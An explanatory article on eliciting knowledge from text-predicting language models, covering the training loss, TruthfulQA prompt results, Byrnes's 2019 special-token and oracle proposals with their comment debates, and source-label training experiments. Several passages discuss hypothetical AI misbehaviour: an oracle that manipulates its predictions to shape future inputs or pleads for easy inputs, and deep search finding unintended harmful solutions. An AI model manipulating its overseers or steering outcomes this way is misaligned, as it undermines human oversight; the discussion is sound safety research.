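# Getting knowledge out of a text-predicting language model with context markers or a direct query interface

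## How text prediction can hide what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a document and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the document and repeats. Developers build the network by self-supervised learning. They hide the next token at each point in a very large collection of text and adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the hidden tokens well. Nobody labels any of the text as true or false. This stage produces a base model. In a later stage, called post-training, developers turn the base model into a chat assistant or agent by training it further to follow instructions or earn rewards.

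Predicting text well takes knowledge, since a network that has learned some chemistry will be better at finishing a sentence in a chemistry paper. But documents also contain mistakes, jokes and fiction, and the network has to predict those too, so a base model may have learned things that its ordinary output does not show. Elicitation means getting a model to reveal or use what it has learned. The two main kinds here are context markers, labels or phrases in the prompt that signal what kind of source the text comes from, and query interfaces, which put questions to the network's internal representation of the world without going through text prediction. In 2019, Steven Byrnes proposed a version of each, with a special token as the marker and a separate interface for queries.

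### What the training objective rewards

Training lowers a single number, the loss. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors that begin in this first stage of training, gives the standard form:

L(θ) = −E Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here x is a document from the training set, xᵢ is its i-th token, θ is the weights, and E is the average over documents. At each position, the network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the author wrote.

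Suppose 1,000 documents share the same opening words, and 700 of them continue with a popular misconception while 300 continue with the correct answer. A network that gives the misconception a probability of 70% and the correct answer 30% has an average loss of about 0.61 at that point (in natural logarithms). A network that gives the correct answer 99% and the misconception 1% has a loss of about 3.23. The second network is the better one to consult, but training moves the weights away from it because its loss is higher.

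Both of these networks ignore the rest of the page, though. If the 300 correct documents are encyclopedia articles with recognizable formatting, a network can use that formatting to predict the correct answer there and the misconception everywhere else, and its loss on the answer approaches zero. To do this, it has to learn both answers and some way to tell which authors write which. This is the main reason to expect hidden knowledge in a base model. However, the loss doesn't require the network to register the encyclopedia's answer as *true*, only as what encyclopedias write.

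Many false outputs don't involve hidden knowledge. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, for 1241 × 123, and it answered 14812 (the product is 152,643). GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough; it was not repeating a common human mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes a broader class of errors to fitting a distribution of text, even when the training text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) estimates the error rate for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that can't be inferred from the rest of the training data. Under fairly mild conditions, a model whose probabilities match actual frequencies invents such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in training. The analysis finds no such statistical minimum for facts that recur or for systematic ones like arithmetic.

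Elicitation can work only if the network learned the right answer during training but outputs a different one.

### A mixture of sources

One way to make that case precise is to treat the training collection as the work of many sources. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) models the network as inferring a latent concept, an unobserved factor that helps explain the text, whenever it makes a prediction. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to truth. It assumes that the training statements came from different agents, each with its own beliefs and style. An agent "BBC", for example, believes that COVID vaccines are safe and writes formally. The paper hypothesizes that truthful agents are similar enough for the network to infer from a prompt whether it is continuing text from one of them.

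Write c for the context, meaning the kind of source that a text comes from. The rules of probability then give

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(c | prompt) · p(answer | c, prompt)

The probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities in each context, weighted by how likely that context is given the prompt. In an invented case with two contexts, the prompt implies that the text is an encyclopedia with probability 0.3 and a forum with probability 0.7. The right answer appears 90% of the time in the encyclopedia and 20% of the time in the forum, so the model is right with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A marker that fixes the context as "encyclopedia" sets that context's weight to 1 and raises the probability of a right answer to 0.90, without changing the network's parameters or anything it learned.

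Real markers will rarely be that decisive. Suppose the marker is ten times as common in encyclopedic text as in forum text. It then raises the odds of the encyclopedia from 3:7 to 30:7. This gives the encyclopedia a weight of about 0.81, and the model is right about 77% of the time. No marker in this example can raise accuracy above 90%, the accuracy of the best source in the mixture.

The result also depends on how an experimenter picks the answer. The 41% assumes random sampling from the model's probabilities, but many experiments take the single most probable answer instead. If all the wrong answers are the same misconception, the model at 41% then outputs that misconception every time. Once the encyclopedia's weight passes 3/7, or about 0.43, it outputs the right answer every time. A weak marker can therefore seem to reveal a lot of hidden knowledge when it has only slightly shifted the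 probabilities of two nearly tied answers.

The formula is an identity, but a trained network may not compute anything close to it. The contexts may not separate cleanly, or a marker may change more than their weights. How closely a network matches the formula is an empirical question, and the answer differs from model to model.

### Stored, extractable, stated, true

"The model knows the answer" can mean several things, and what an experiment shows depends on which of them it tested. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of four sizes, "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The largest, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. This is what the model states by default with that prompt. Its weights probably store both the superstition and the fact that glass breaks, since both are all over the internet. What someone can extract depends on the method,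 and a different prompt might well have produced the answer that the glass breaks. Whether an answer is true depends on what actually happens when a mirror is smashed, which no measurement of the network can settle.

Trying to extract an answer from a model gives evidence about what the model stores, but that evidence can mislead. A failed attempt may only mean that the method was poor. A successful one may mean that the method supplied the answer itself, for instance because a classifier learned to spot correct answers by their wording. A method can also work perfectly and return a falsehood, if the weights store a falsehood. Lin and colleagues scored only what the model wrote, noting in a footnote that the interpretability research of the time gave no systematic way to decide whether a model really "knows" an answer.

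Some methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes inside its layers while processing an input, instead of its output. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one property, such as the truth of a statement, from activations. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* reports linear probes, one for each layer, that predict whether a model's response will be truthful. Other probes have found evidence of knowledge that a model holds but does not state. Even a probe that works leaves the question of what the model stores partly open, and the personas paper discusses whether its "truthful persona" tracks truth or only superficial features that go with truthful text.

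### Imitative falsehoods

TruthfulQA is the standard demonstration that text prediction can favour a false answer, though it is now five years old and mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues define an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to provoke such answers. When asked about cracking your knuckles, for example, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" therefore passes, so they also scored whether each answer was informative.

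The best model and prompt gave truthful answers 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. GPT-3's truthfulness fell from 37.0% at 350 million parameters to 20.4% at 175 billion. Part of that fall occurred because small models gave less informative answers. Only 72.7% of the smallest model's answers were informative, compared with 97.6% of the largest model's, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%.

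The selection of questions is also a problem. The authors had tested 437 of them on the largest GPT-3 and thrown out those it consistently got right, so its score was bound to be low. They had reasonable replies. GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that played no part in the filtering, showed a similar decline with size. Larger models also did better when the authors changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. For example, GPT-3 answered incorrectly that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. The error therefore looks like imitation of a common belief rather than trouble with the form of the question.

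The paper's comparison of prompts is its most useful part for understanding context markers. The "helpful" prompt introduces a Professor Smith, who is told to interpret questions literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt shows a conspiracy theorist's answers to other questions.

| Prompt (GPT-3, 175 billion parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative |
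| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions and answers (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Question alone | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The Professor Smith prompt nearly triples the truthfulness score, but 34.5 of the 37.7 percentage points gained come from answers that are true but uninformative. Only 3.2 points come from answers that are both true and informative, so the gain is not like the jump from 41% to 90% in the invented example. A plain blog post prompt did slightly better on true and informative answers without an expert persona. The Professor Smith prompt also combines an expert persona with an explicit instruction to abstain, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

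Of the informative answers under the Professor Smith prompt, about 34% were true, against about 19% under the default prompt. So the model seems to have abstained more often on questions it would otherwise have got wrong than on those it would have got right. That could reflect some internal signal of doubt, or only that odd-sounding questions make "no comment" a more likely reply. The conspiracy prompt gives clearer evidence that context matters, since it cut the number of answers that were both true and informative by about two fifths without changing how often answers were informative.

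TruthfulQA has since been found to have flaws, mostly in its multiple-choice versions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice format without access to the question. A new version, released in response, offers one correct and one incorrect answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on the answer choices alone. It picked the correct answer 83% of the time in the new version, compared with 50% for guessing.

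Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% with a much cruder tool, a logistic regression on six surface features such as answer length, hedging and the number of negations. They still call TruthfulQA the de facto benchmark in its area, and they released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 answer pairs, on which the same features do barely better than chance. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) says there is also evidence that test material from the benchmark has got into training data.

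The multiple-choice shortcuts don't affect the 2021 results in the table, which come from free-form answers scored by human judges. But they can mislead anyone who trains a probe or classifier on TruthfulQA's answer pairs to detect truth, because it may learn to detect the word "no" instead.

### Base models and post-trained models

GPT-3 in 2021 was a base model. The leading systems of 2026 have all had heavy post-training, so results on base models do not necessarily apply to them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a plain-language account of the same idea, Anthropic describes post-training as promoting responses in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful and suppressing ineffective or harmful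 ones.

If that is roughly right, post-training has already put most of the mixture's weight on one context before the user types anything, so an extra marker in the prompt may have little effect. Post-training may also change which answers the Assistant gives, in ways the mixture formula does not predict. A marker that helps a base model a great deal could do nothing for the assistant built from it, or could work differently.

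Methods that read activations may carry over better from base models to post-trained ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared the internals of base and post-trained models and found that post-training did not change where they store factual knowledge. The direction in activation space that corresponds to truthfulness was also highly similar in the two, and the base model's direction worked for interventions on the post-trained model. The direction for refusing a request differed. These results give some reason to think that what a probe learns about truth in a base model survives post-training, but they do not show that it survives the much heavier reinforcement learning used for the newest agents.

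Going back to a base model does not guarantee a clean experiment either, because the model may have memorized the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Some reproduced other questions from the same test set word for word, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval and their reference solutions. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. Base models are trained to continue documents, and here the document was the test file. If a context marker raised such a model's score, it might only have made the test file a more likely continuation.

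## The 2019 proposal: a special token or a separate interface

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist and focuses on brain algorithms, made his proposal in August 2019, when GPT-2 was OpenAI's newest language model. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a post he labels as brainstorming, he asks what would follow if developers reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, through self-supervised learning alone. He raises the special token and the separate interface only as an open question about how to reach a model's hidden knowledge, and he gives most of the detail in replies to a commenter.

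Byrnes treated text prediction as a way to build a world model, the network's internal representation of how things are and how they depend on one another. The training doesn't include answering questions, so somebody has to add that ability afterwards. He suspected that this would be easier than using reinforcement learning to reward a system for good answers, because nobody can yet grade the answers people most want. He also expected a model trained on human writing to learn how words map onto the world, which should help people ask it questions.

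The obvious way to get answers from the model is to have it fill in blanks, but Byrnes saw that it will then predict what a flawed human might say on the topic. He suggested flagging some training inputs as highly reliable and putting the same flag on the question. He also wondered whether it would be better to build a new interface into the world model itself.

### Three conditions for going beyond human knowledge

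Charlie Steiner replied in the comments by imagining that developers trained GPT-3, which did not yet exist, on a pile of medical textbooks and prompted it for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Steiner expected it to output what humans have said about curing the disease.

Byrnes disagreed in his reply and listed three requirements for getting knowledge that humans don't already have: training has to push the system to understand the world better than humans do, the system has to be capable of it, and the interface has to let people extract the result. He was "pretty confident in all three".

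His argument about pressure uses the example of a journal article that reports how a treated cell looked under the microscope, with the description blanked out. The cell determines what goes in the blank, or should, rather than the researchers' opinions. A network that understands biology better will guess better, even after it has overtaken every human biologist. This seems right, because people often write down things they could not have predicted, so their ability doesn't limit that of a network that predicts their text.

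But the pressure may be weak. Suppose a network with human-level knowledge of biology gives the right word a probability of 60%, and one that knows more gives it 90%. The loss at that word falls by ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Averaged over an article of 8,000 tokens, the gain is about 0.00005 per token. The network can often get the same gain more easily by copying the result from the abstract earlier in the article. Training also pushes the network to predict the *reported* result. If a treatment works in half of all experiments, but labs publish so selectively that 90% of articles report success, the network with the lowest loss will predict success with 90% probability.

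On capacity, Byrnes assumed that someone would eventually invent good enough algorithms, and guessed that they would resemble the brain's. He thought it somewhat less likely, though not impossible, that scaling up the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, would be enough. Today's leading systems are not a clean test of this condition, because his claim was about prediction alone and they have also had heavy post-training.

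Byrnes's proposed interface was to write the same kind of sentence about an experiment that nobody has done yet and let the model fill in the blank. One advantage is that someone can then do the experiment and check the answer. But this method suits questions with short answers in a form common in the literature, and a cure for Alzheimer's would meet neither condition. The output would also still be a forecast of what an article would report, including any publication bias.

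### The training distribution, and two ways around it

Steiner accepted that even a text-only system would be under some pressure to surpass humans, but he didn't think this solved the problem. Even if the model in some sense understood the cure, it would still output the most probable continuation of the prompt, based on its training distribution (the mix of text it learned to predict). If human writing on some topic is untrustworthy, the model will learn to produce untrustworthy text on that topic too.

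He similarly worried that a model that gives an average of what people write about moral dilemmas would be a poor guide for anyone who wants something better than the average. Byrnes answered that he wouldn't want the system to endorse an ethical theory anyway, and that he would ask it narrower questions, such as whether a decision is compatible with the principles people profess.

On the general point, Byrnes agreed that extracting information from a self-supervised learner was "a hard and open problem". He then described two approaches.

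**The special token.** GPT-2 could imitate both middle-school essays and fan fiction, so it had learned that different contexts have different word statistics. Byrnes wanted to teach a model one more context, in which the text reflects truths beyond what any human knows. He pointed out that no such text exists. As an example of what might work instead, he suggested putting a special token in the 50 clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written, and then in the question.

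In the mixture formula, the token is supposed to shift the weight to a context that contributed nothing to the training data. Whether it does depends on how the model generalizes from 50 examples. The token could mean "what is true" or "what the best human scientists write", and those two readings predict almost the same text. Suppose the main claim of a top article is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If they are all right, the articles raise the odds of "what is true" over the other reading by a factor of about 13. That may not be enough, because no other document in the collection comes from a source that is always right. In the other 92% of cases, at least one marked article makes a false claim, which is grounds for ruling out "what is true" altogether if the model can detect the error.

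Fifty celebrated articles will share a formal style and probably come from a handful of journals, so the token might also come to stand for that style or those journals. It would probably get answers about as good as the best scientists' writing, which would still be useful but less than Byrnes wanted. Later experiments with markers for high quality give some evidence of how far a model can extrapolate beyond its examples.

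Byrnes's alternative was to forget about text prediction and build a separate interface to the model's knowledge. He pictured a vaguely brain-like world model, a data structure with billions of discrete concepts and transformations between them, such as composition, cause and effect, and analogy. The concepts sit in the top layer of a hierarchy whose lowest layer consists of probability distributions over short snippets of text. Normal prediction has to end in that lowest layer, whereas the new interface would connect directly to the concepts. Byrnes wrote, "I have no idea how to build a new interface into this data structure". He didn't know what it would look like either, but he saw no reason why it should be impossible.

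That is thin support for a research direction. At a minimum, the interface would have to find the concepts that a question refers to, work out what follows from them and put the result into words. In April 2021, Byrnes described how hard even finding the concepts might be. He imagined showing an AGI the word "deception" and seeing a few thousand entries in its world model become active, then showing it a video of Alice deceiving Bob and looking for entries that were active both times. The overlap might be the AGI's concept of deception, but he didn't know how anyone could tell.

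He had also assumed that the concepts would be discrete entries. A Transformer's weights are numbers that aren't labeled by concept, although researchers have since found evidence of concepts and relations inside Transformers.

### Hard questions need search

Steiner also objected that the proposal left out search. Unless a network already contains something like a ready-made cure for Alzheimer's, finding one takes many logical steps that gradually narrow the possibilities. An AI that can produce the cure must therefore run a search, either explicitly or somewhere in its internal state.

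This matters for safety because of what Steiner called idiot-proofness. A model that predicts human language well will interpret a request for an Alzheimer's cure as a request for an ordinary medical one. It won't propose blowing up the world, even though that would also end Alzheimer's. A deep search over possible outcomes loses much of this protection because it can find the equivalent of adversarial examples, solutions that fit the search criterion but that nobody intended or would accept.

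Byrnes disagreed, replying that search would be everywhere in future self-supervised systems. If such a system had to complete "The proof of this theorem is" and had time to think, it would search its mathematical concepts and invent new ones. He considered this no more dangerous in itself than a program that searches for a word in a file. He could imagine the search algorithm seizing more computing power, but thought it unlikely. He could also imagine it printing a manipulative result, but saw no way for that to happen under his safety constraints.

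When Steiner explained that he was concerned about surprising solutions, not search itself, Byrnes replied that users could ask follow-up questions. A user who gets a design for a new drug could ask how it works, or how it might change a typical person's life in 20 years. Byrnes thought people should be able to use the system safely as long as it isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

But this reply assumes that extracting knowledge is already a solved problem. If the follow-up questions go through ordinary text prediction, the model will answer as the likely author of such a document would, and that author may have missed the side effect too. Steiner's argument is stronger here. He later said that he had badly underestimated how useful it would be to have language models simulate human reasoning in text. But he still thought that anything able to find a cure quickly must be doing some inhuman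 reasoning, and that simulating such reasoning is not safe by default.

### Why a passive world model looked safe

Byrnes meant something narrow by "safe". The system would not use its world model to plan ahead towards consequences in the real world. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* gives four constraints under which he believed this would hold:

- The system is an oracle, which answers questions and takes no other actions.
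- People ask it only counterfactual questions that leave AGI out, such as how someone might design a better solar cell if there were no AGIs in the world.
- Developers fix the training data and its order in advance, and they freeze the world model before anyone asks it a question.
- Questions and answers go through a wrapper around the existing fill-in-the-blank interface.

The special token is compatible with all four constraints, but the separate interface breaks the last one. Byrnes's safety argument therefore did not cover the separate interface, which is the option that would avoid text prediction. He did say that some of the constraints were probably stricter than necessary.

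Byrnes argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, would not push a system built to predict files to threaten people until they feed it files full of zeros, which are easy to predict. After a bad prediction, gradient descent changes the weights so that the network would have been more likely to get that particular blank right. The data are already fixed, so it does not reinforce seeking easier files. If the network developed such a strategy anyway, further training would be just as likely to discard it.

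About two weeks earlier, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), he had wanted to go further and build a world model with no concept of "me" in it. By August he thought this was unnecessary and might make the world model worse, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something.

The second purpose of the counterfactual questions is to avoid self-fulfilling predictions. An answer that influences the world it describes can make itself come true, and imagining a world without AGIs avoids that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a much more systematic treatment of getting useful outputs by conditioning, warns of another danger that this premise may help with: potentially fatal problems when a predictive model predicts the output of other AI systems. A prompt for a brilliant paper from the future could cause this if the most likely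 author of such a paper is an AI. The premise "there are no AGIs" excludes that author only if the model conditions on it. A text predictor might instead treat the premise as one more sentence in a document that an AI could have written.

### Manipulative predictions

In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, published thirteen days after the original post, Byrnes (2019) was less confident in the safety argument. The argument depends on fixed data, and he now considered an interactive environment, where the system's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs or internal states.

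In Byrnes's main example, developers ask a system to name a promising, under-explored material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whatever it names. The system is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and it has learned from experience that articles on its answer will follow. Articles on pyrite tend to be implausible nonsense, while those on hematite are clear and sensible. If the system picks the most coherent overall story, the articles it expects count in favour of hematite. It would then be choosing its answer partly for the effect on its future inputs, which Byrnes called manipulation.

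A commenter with the username interstice objected that a consistent probability distribution doesn't behave this way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4. Confusing articles are hard to predict word for word, so suppose the likeliest single article on pyrite has a probability of one in a million, against one in ten thousand for hematite. The most probable complete text then starts with hematite, by a factor of about 67. But the probabilities of all the possible articles after "pyrite" add up to 1, however confusing they are, so a program that samples from the distribution will output pyrite 60% of the time. The effect comes from searching for the most probable complete text, and sampling removes it.

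Byrnes accepted the logic but not the conclusion. He expected real systems to use heuristics, as people do, and to make similar mistakes. For example, learning that x causes y should make y seem more likely, but people who already find y implausible sometimes decide instead that x must be less likely.

His other example was a system that interrupts a news story to write that it is trapped in a computer chip and needs an input of zeros, because it has come to believe that somebody might respond. Interstice thought gradient descent would prevent this. Training would immediately penalize the plea as a terrible prediction of the next words, and would not reward it for the easily predicted zeros that might follow. Byrnes replied that next-word prediction already requires some looking ahead, since choosing between "a" and "an" depends on the word after. A system that searches for any pattern that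 helps with this might form hypotheses about its own situation as a side effect.

Neither of them had experimental evidence. Interstice said that the problem did not seem to occur in the machine learning systems of the time, and Byrnes left testing it on Transformers as a "homework problem" for readers. Byrnes suggested some ways to keep a system from learning about the interaction firsthand, such as rolling the network back to an earlier state between an output and the inputs that result from it. He found it much harder to stop a system from working out by abstract reasoning that it is an AI and that people react to what it writes.

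By June 2021, Byrnes was less worried about the pyrite problem. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) describes it as one of many reasoning errors that a system would probably correct by itself as it learned. He was also no longer hoping for an iron-clad guarantee, as he had been in 2019.

The same post describes a hazard that applies more directly to a query interface. Suppose people secretly read a learning system's expectations about share prices. When it keeps expecting a price to rise, they buy the shares, and the price goes up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing. Its optimistic predictions therefore come true more often than its pessimistic ones, and it gradually stops predicting falls, even though nobody intended this and the system wasn't trying to influence anything. Byrnes suggests that people could switch learning off for good before they look inside,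 keep their decisions from affecting the system's later data, or tell the system what they read so that it can learn the true cause.

### Why Byrnes lost interest

A note at the top of the original post now says that Byrnes is no longer excited about this direction and refers readers to section 7.2 of his April 2021 survey of approaches to controlling AGI. His reason there is largely unrelated to manipulation. He had stopped believing that a system trained only by self-supervised learning could be competent enough to help make more powerful AI safe, or useful enough that people might plausibly agree never to build anything more capable.

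Byrnes had come to think that building new knowledge takes reinforcement learning. He thought GPT-3 answered questions the way a person does when the answer to a tricky question just comes to mind. For harder questions, a system has to break the problem down, brainstorm and give up on dead ends. He compared this to winning a video game, and thought a system would need rewards to learn it. He had the same doubt about Microscope AI, the idea of learning from a trained network by studying its insides instead of running it as an agent. He wasn't certain, and mentioned that someone had recently tried to talk him back into pure self-supervised learning and had left him mostly confused.

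This is close to Steiner's point that a system able to answer hard questions would be searching. Steiner worried that the search could be dangerous, whereas Byrnes now doubted that prediction alone would produce a good enough searcher. The heavy reinforcement learning used to train the newest agents fits Byrnes's view, though developers might also prefer it because it is a cheaper way to get the same abilities.

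Byrnes gave up on one of his three conditions, capacity. His reason doesn't affect the problem of extracting what a predictor has already learned, such as the right answer to a medical question that most of its training documents get wrong.

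## Source labels in training data

Byrnes's special token can work only if a network learns from marked examples to treat the text after the token differently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a network can learn this without anyone telling it what the token means, at least under artificial conditions. They measured how much knowledge a network stores during training. There is weaker evidence that putting a label in front of a question gets more of that knowledge out.

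### A token on biographies

Because nobody can count the facts in real text, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a working city determined by the employer. Every attribute had 50 sentence templates, so the same facts appeared repeatedly in the training data in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an exposure.

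They measured the capacity ratio, which is the number of bits of knowledge a network has learned divided by its number of parameters (its individual weights). For N people and P parameters,

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible sets of attributes. The network's average loss per person is p₁ on the name and p₂ on the attributes, counting only the tokens that carry the information. If the network predicts attributes at random, e^p₂ equals S₀ and it counts as storing no bits about them. If it predicts all the correct attributes with certainty, p₂ is zero and it counts as storing log₂ S₀, about 47.6 bits per person.

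Names work a little differently because even a perfect network can't predict whose biography comes next, so the best possible p₁ is ln N. With 100,000 people, that leaves log₂(1,600), or about 10.6 bits per person, for learning which names exist. The whole collection then holds about 5.8 million bits, and a network of 2.9 million parameters that learned all of it would have a capacity ratio of 2 bits per parameter. Networks of many sizes peaked at about that ratio after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and at about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

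The paper also tested whether the networks could answer questions about the facts they had learned. After further training on questions and answers about half of the people, the networks could answer most questions about the other half. This required varied wording in the biographies. When every biography had a single fixed wording, the networks could recite the text but answered almost no questions about it, as Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work.

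They then diluted the biographies so that only 1/8 of the training tokens came from the original, "useful" people. The other 7/8 came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people so large that few of them appeared more than once or twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the capacity ratio for those facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Longer training made up for much of this loss. Compared with a network given 100 exposures and no junk, the ratio was lower by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000.

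Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. With 300 exposures, the loss disappeared, but the baseline was again 100 exposures without junk, so matching it still took three times as many exposures.

### How a network finds the useful label

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from the capacity results that language models can detect on their own which sources are rich in knowledge. Those results don't show how the models do this, but the loss suggests a mechanism.

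There are 263 possible employers, so the network's loss when it guesses a stranger's employer is about ln 263, or 5.6. If the same person appears 100 more times, storing the employer removes nearly all of that loss on those later appearances. If the person never appears again, storing the employer doesn't reduce the loss, and the network does best to keep spreading its probability evenly over all the employers.

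Without the token, the network can distinguish a useful person from a junk one only if it has already stored the useful person's name, because the names look alike. Each junk biography also pulls the weights towards facts that will not come up again. The token gives the network a cue from the start. A rule such as "look the person up if the token is there, and otherwise guess evenly" lowers the loss, so gradient descent should strengthen it, and the junk should then disturb the stored facts less.

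Two further results fit this explanation. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm, presumably because the network soon learned it. The token also worked when it marked the junk instead of the useful text, so it seems to help by separating the two kinds of text, whichever kind it marks.

The same kind of program invented both sets of people, and the "useful" ones differ only in that they appear repeatedly. A false rumour repeated on thousands of websites would also count as useful. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a label helps a network decide which of two conflicting claims to believe. Other researchers have tested that question directly.

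### Web addresses in front of real documents

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested labelling every training document with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trace the general idea to CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues released in September 2019, a month after Byrnes's post. CTRL's training documents began with "control codes", such as the source domain, which a user could later choose from to steer what the model wrote. Keskar and colleagues wanted control over aspects of the output such as style, whereas Gao and colleagues mainly wanted a network that learned more from the same amount of text.

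The MeCo method has two stages. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line giving its domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The network receives this line as input, but the loss counts only the document's tokens, because early tests suggested that learning to predict the labels slightly hurt performance. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels. Networks trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 on ten question-answering and reasoning tests when given no label, compared with 55.7 for standard training.

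With both stages, a 1.6-billion-parameter network trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Labels take almost no work to add, since web collections usually record the addresses, so saving a third of the training text would be valuable.

The gain was uneven, though. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose by 5.2 points and TruthfulQA by 3.3, and together they account for 85% of the improvement in the average. Three of the ten tests got worse. TruthfulQA's share of the gain is hard to interpret because its answer choices are so easy to exploit. The budget also allowed only one training run per setting. But labels helped at every model size from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three collections of web text, which makes a fluke less likely.

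The labelled network was no better at predicting unlabelled text. Its perplexity (lower is better), a measure of the prediction error that training minimizes, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for standard training and 12.9 for standard training on 240 billion tokens.

### What the label does during training

Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, so that en.wikipedia.org might become "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average stayed at 56.7. In training, a label therefore only needs to mark certain documents as belonging together. It can work without meaning anything, as the biography token did.

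Other labels gave similar results if they divided the text finely enough:

| Label during training | Example | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 55.7 |
| Ending of the domain | org | 56.2 |
| Only the most common 0.2% of domains | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Topic written by another model | "Technology leader biography" | 56.6 |
| Domain | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
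| Full address | the address of a single article | 56.8 |

The paper offers two explanations. The network may learn which groups are worth more attention, as in the biography experiment, or it may simply organize its knowledge better without learning which groups are good. The random strings can't distinguish between these explanations, because a network could learn that "7dsjuj3a-olp0" marks good text as easily as it could learn that "Wikipedia" does.

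Someone who wants to use a label in a question needs to know which one to pick, and a random string doesn't help them choose. Real addresses are more useful here because people understand them, and the network can also interpret them to some extent.

### Asking a question with a label

To test labels at question time, Gao and colleagues put an address in front of each prompt. They gave the trained 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo network questions with no solved examples, a format known as zero-shot. The two addresses in the table belong to a trivia site and to an anonymous message board known for offensive posts:

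| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

This is the clearest evidence here that a source label can get more right answers out of a network. The weights are the same in every row, yet accuracy on CommonsenseQA is 7.3 points higher with the trivia site's address than with 4chan's. Compared with no label, the trivia site raises accuracy by 6.2 points and 4chan lowers it by 1.1.

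Besides being more reliable than a message board, a trivia site probably looks more like the test, with short questions and short factual answers, so the label may help by indicating a quiz format. Invented addresses tailored to each test, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, also gave good results. That site doesn't exist, so the network can't have learned how reliable it is. It must be using the words in the address, and "fact" and "quiz" suggest both accuracy and a format. The Professor Smith prompt for GPT-3 similarly mixed two possible causes.

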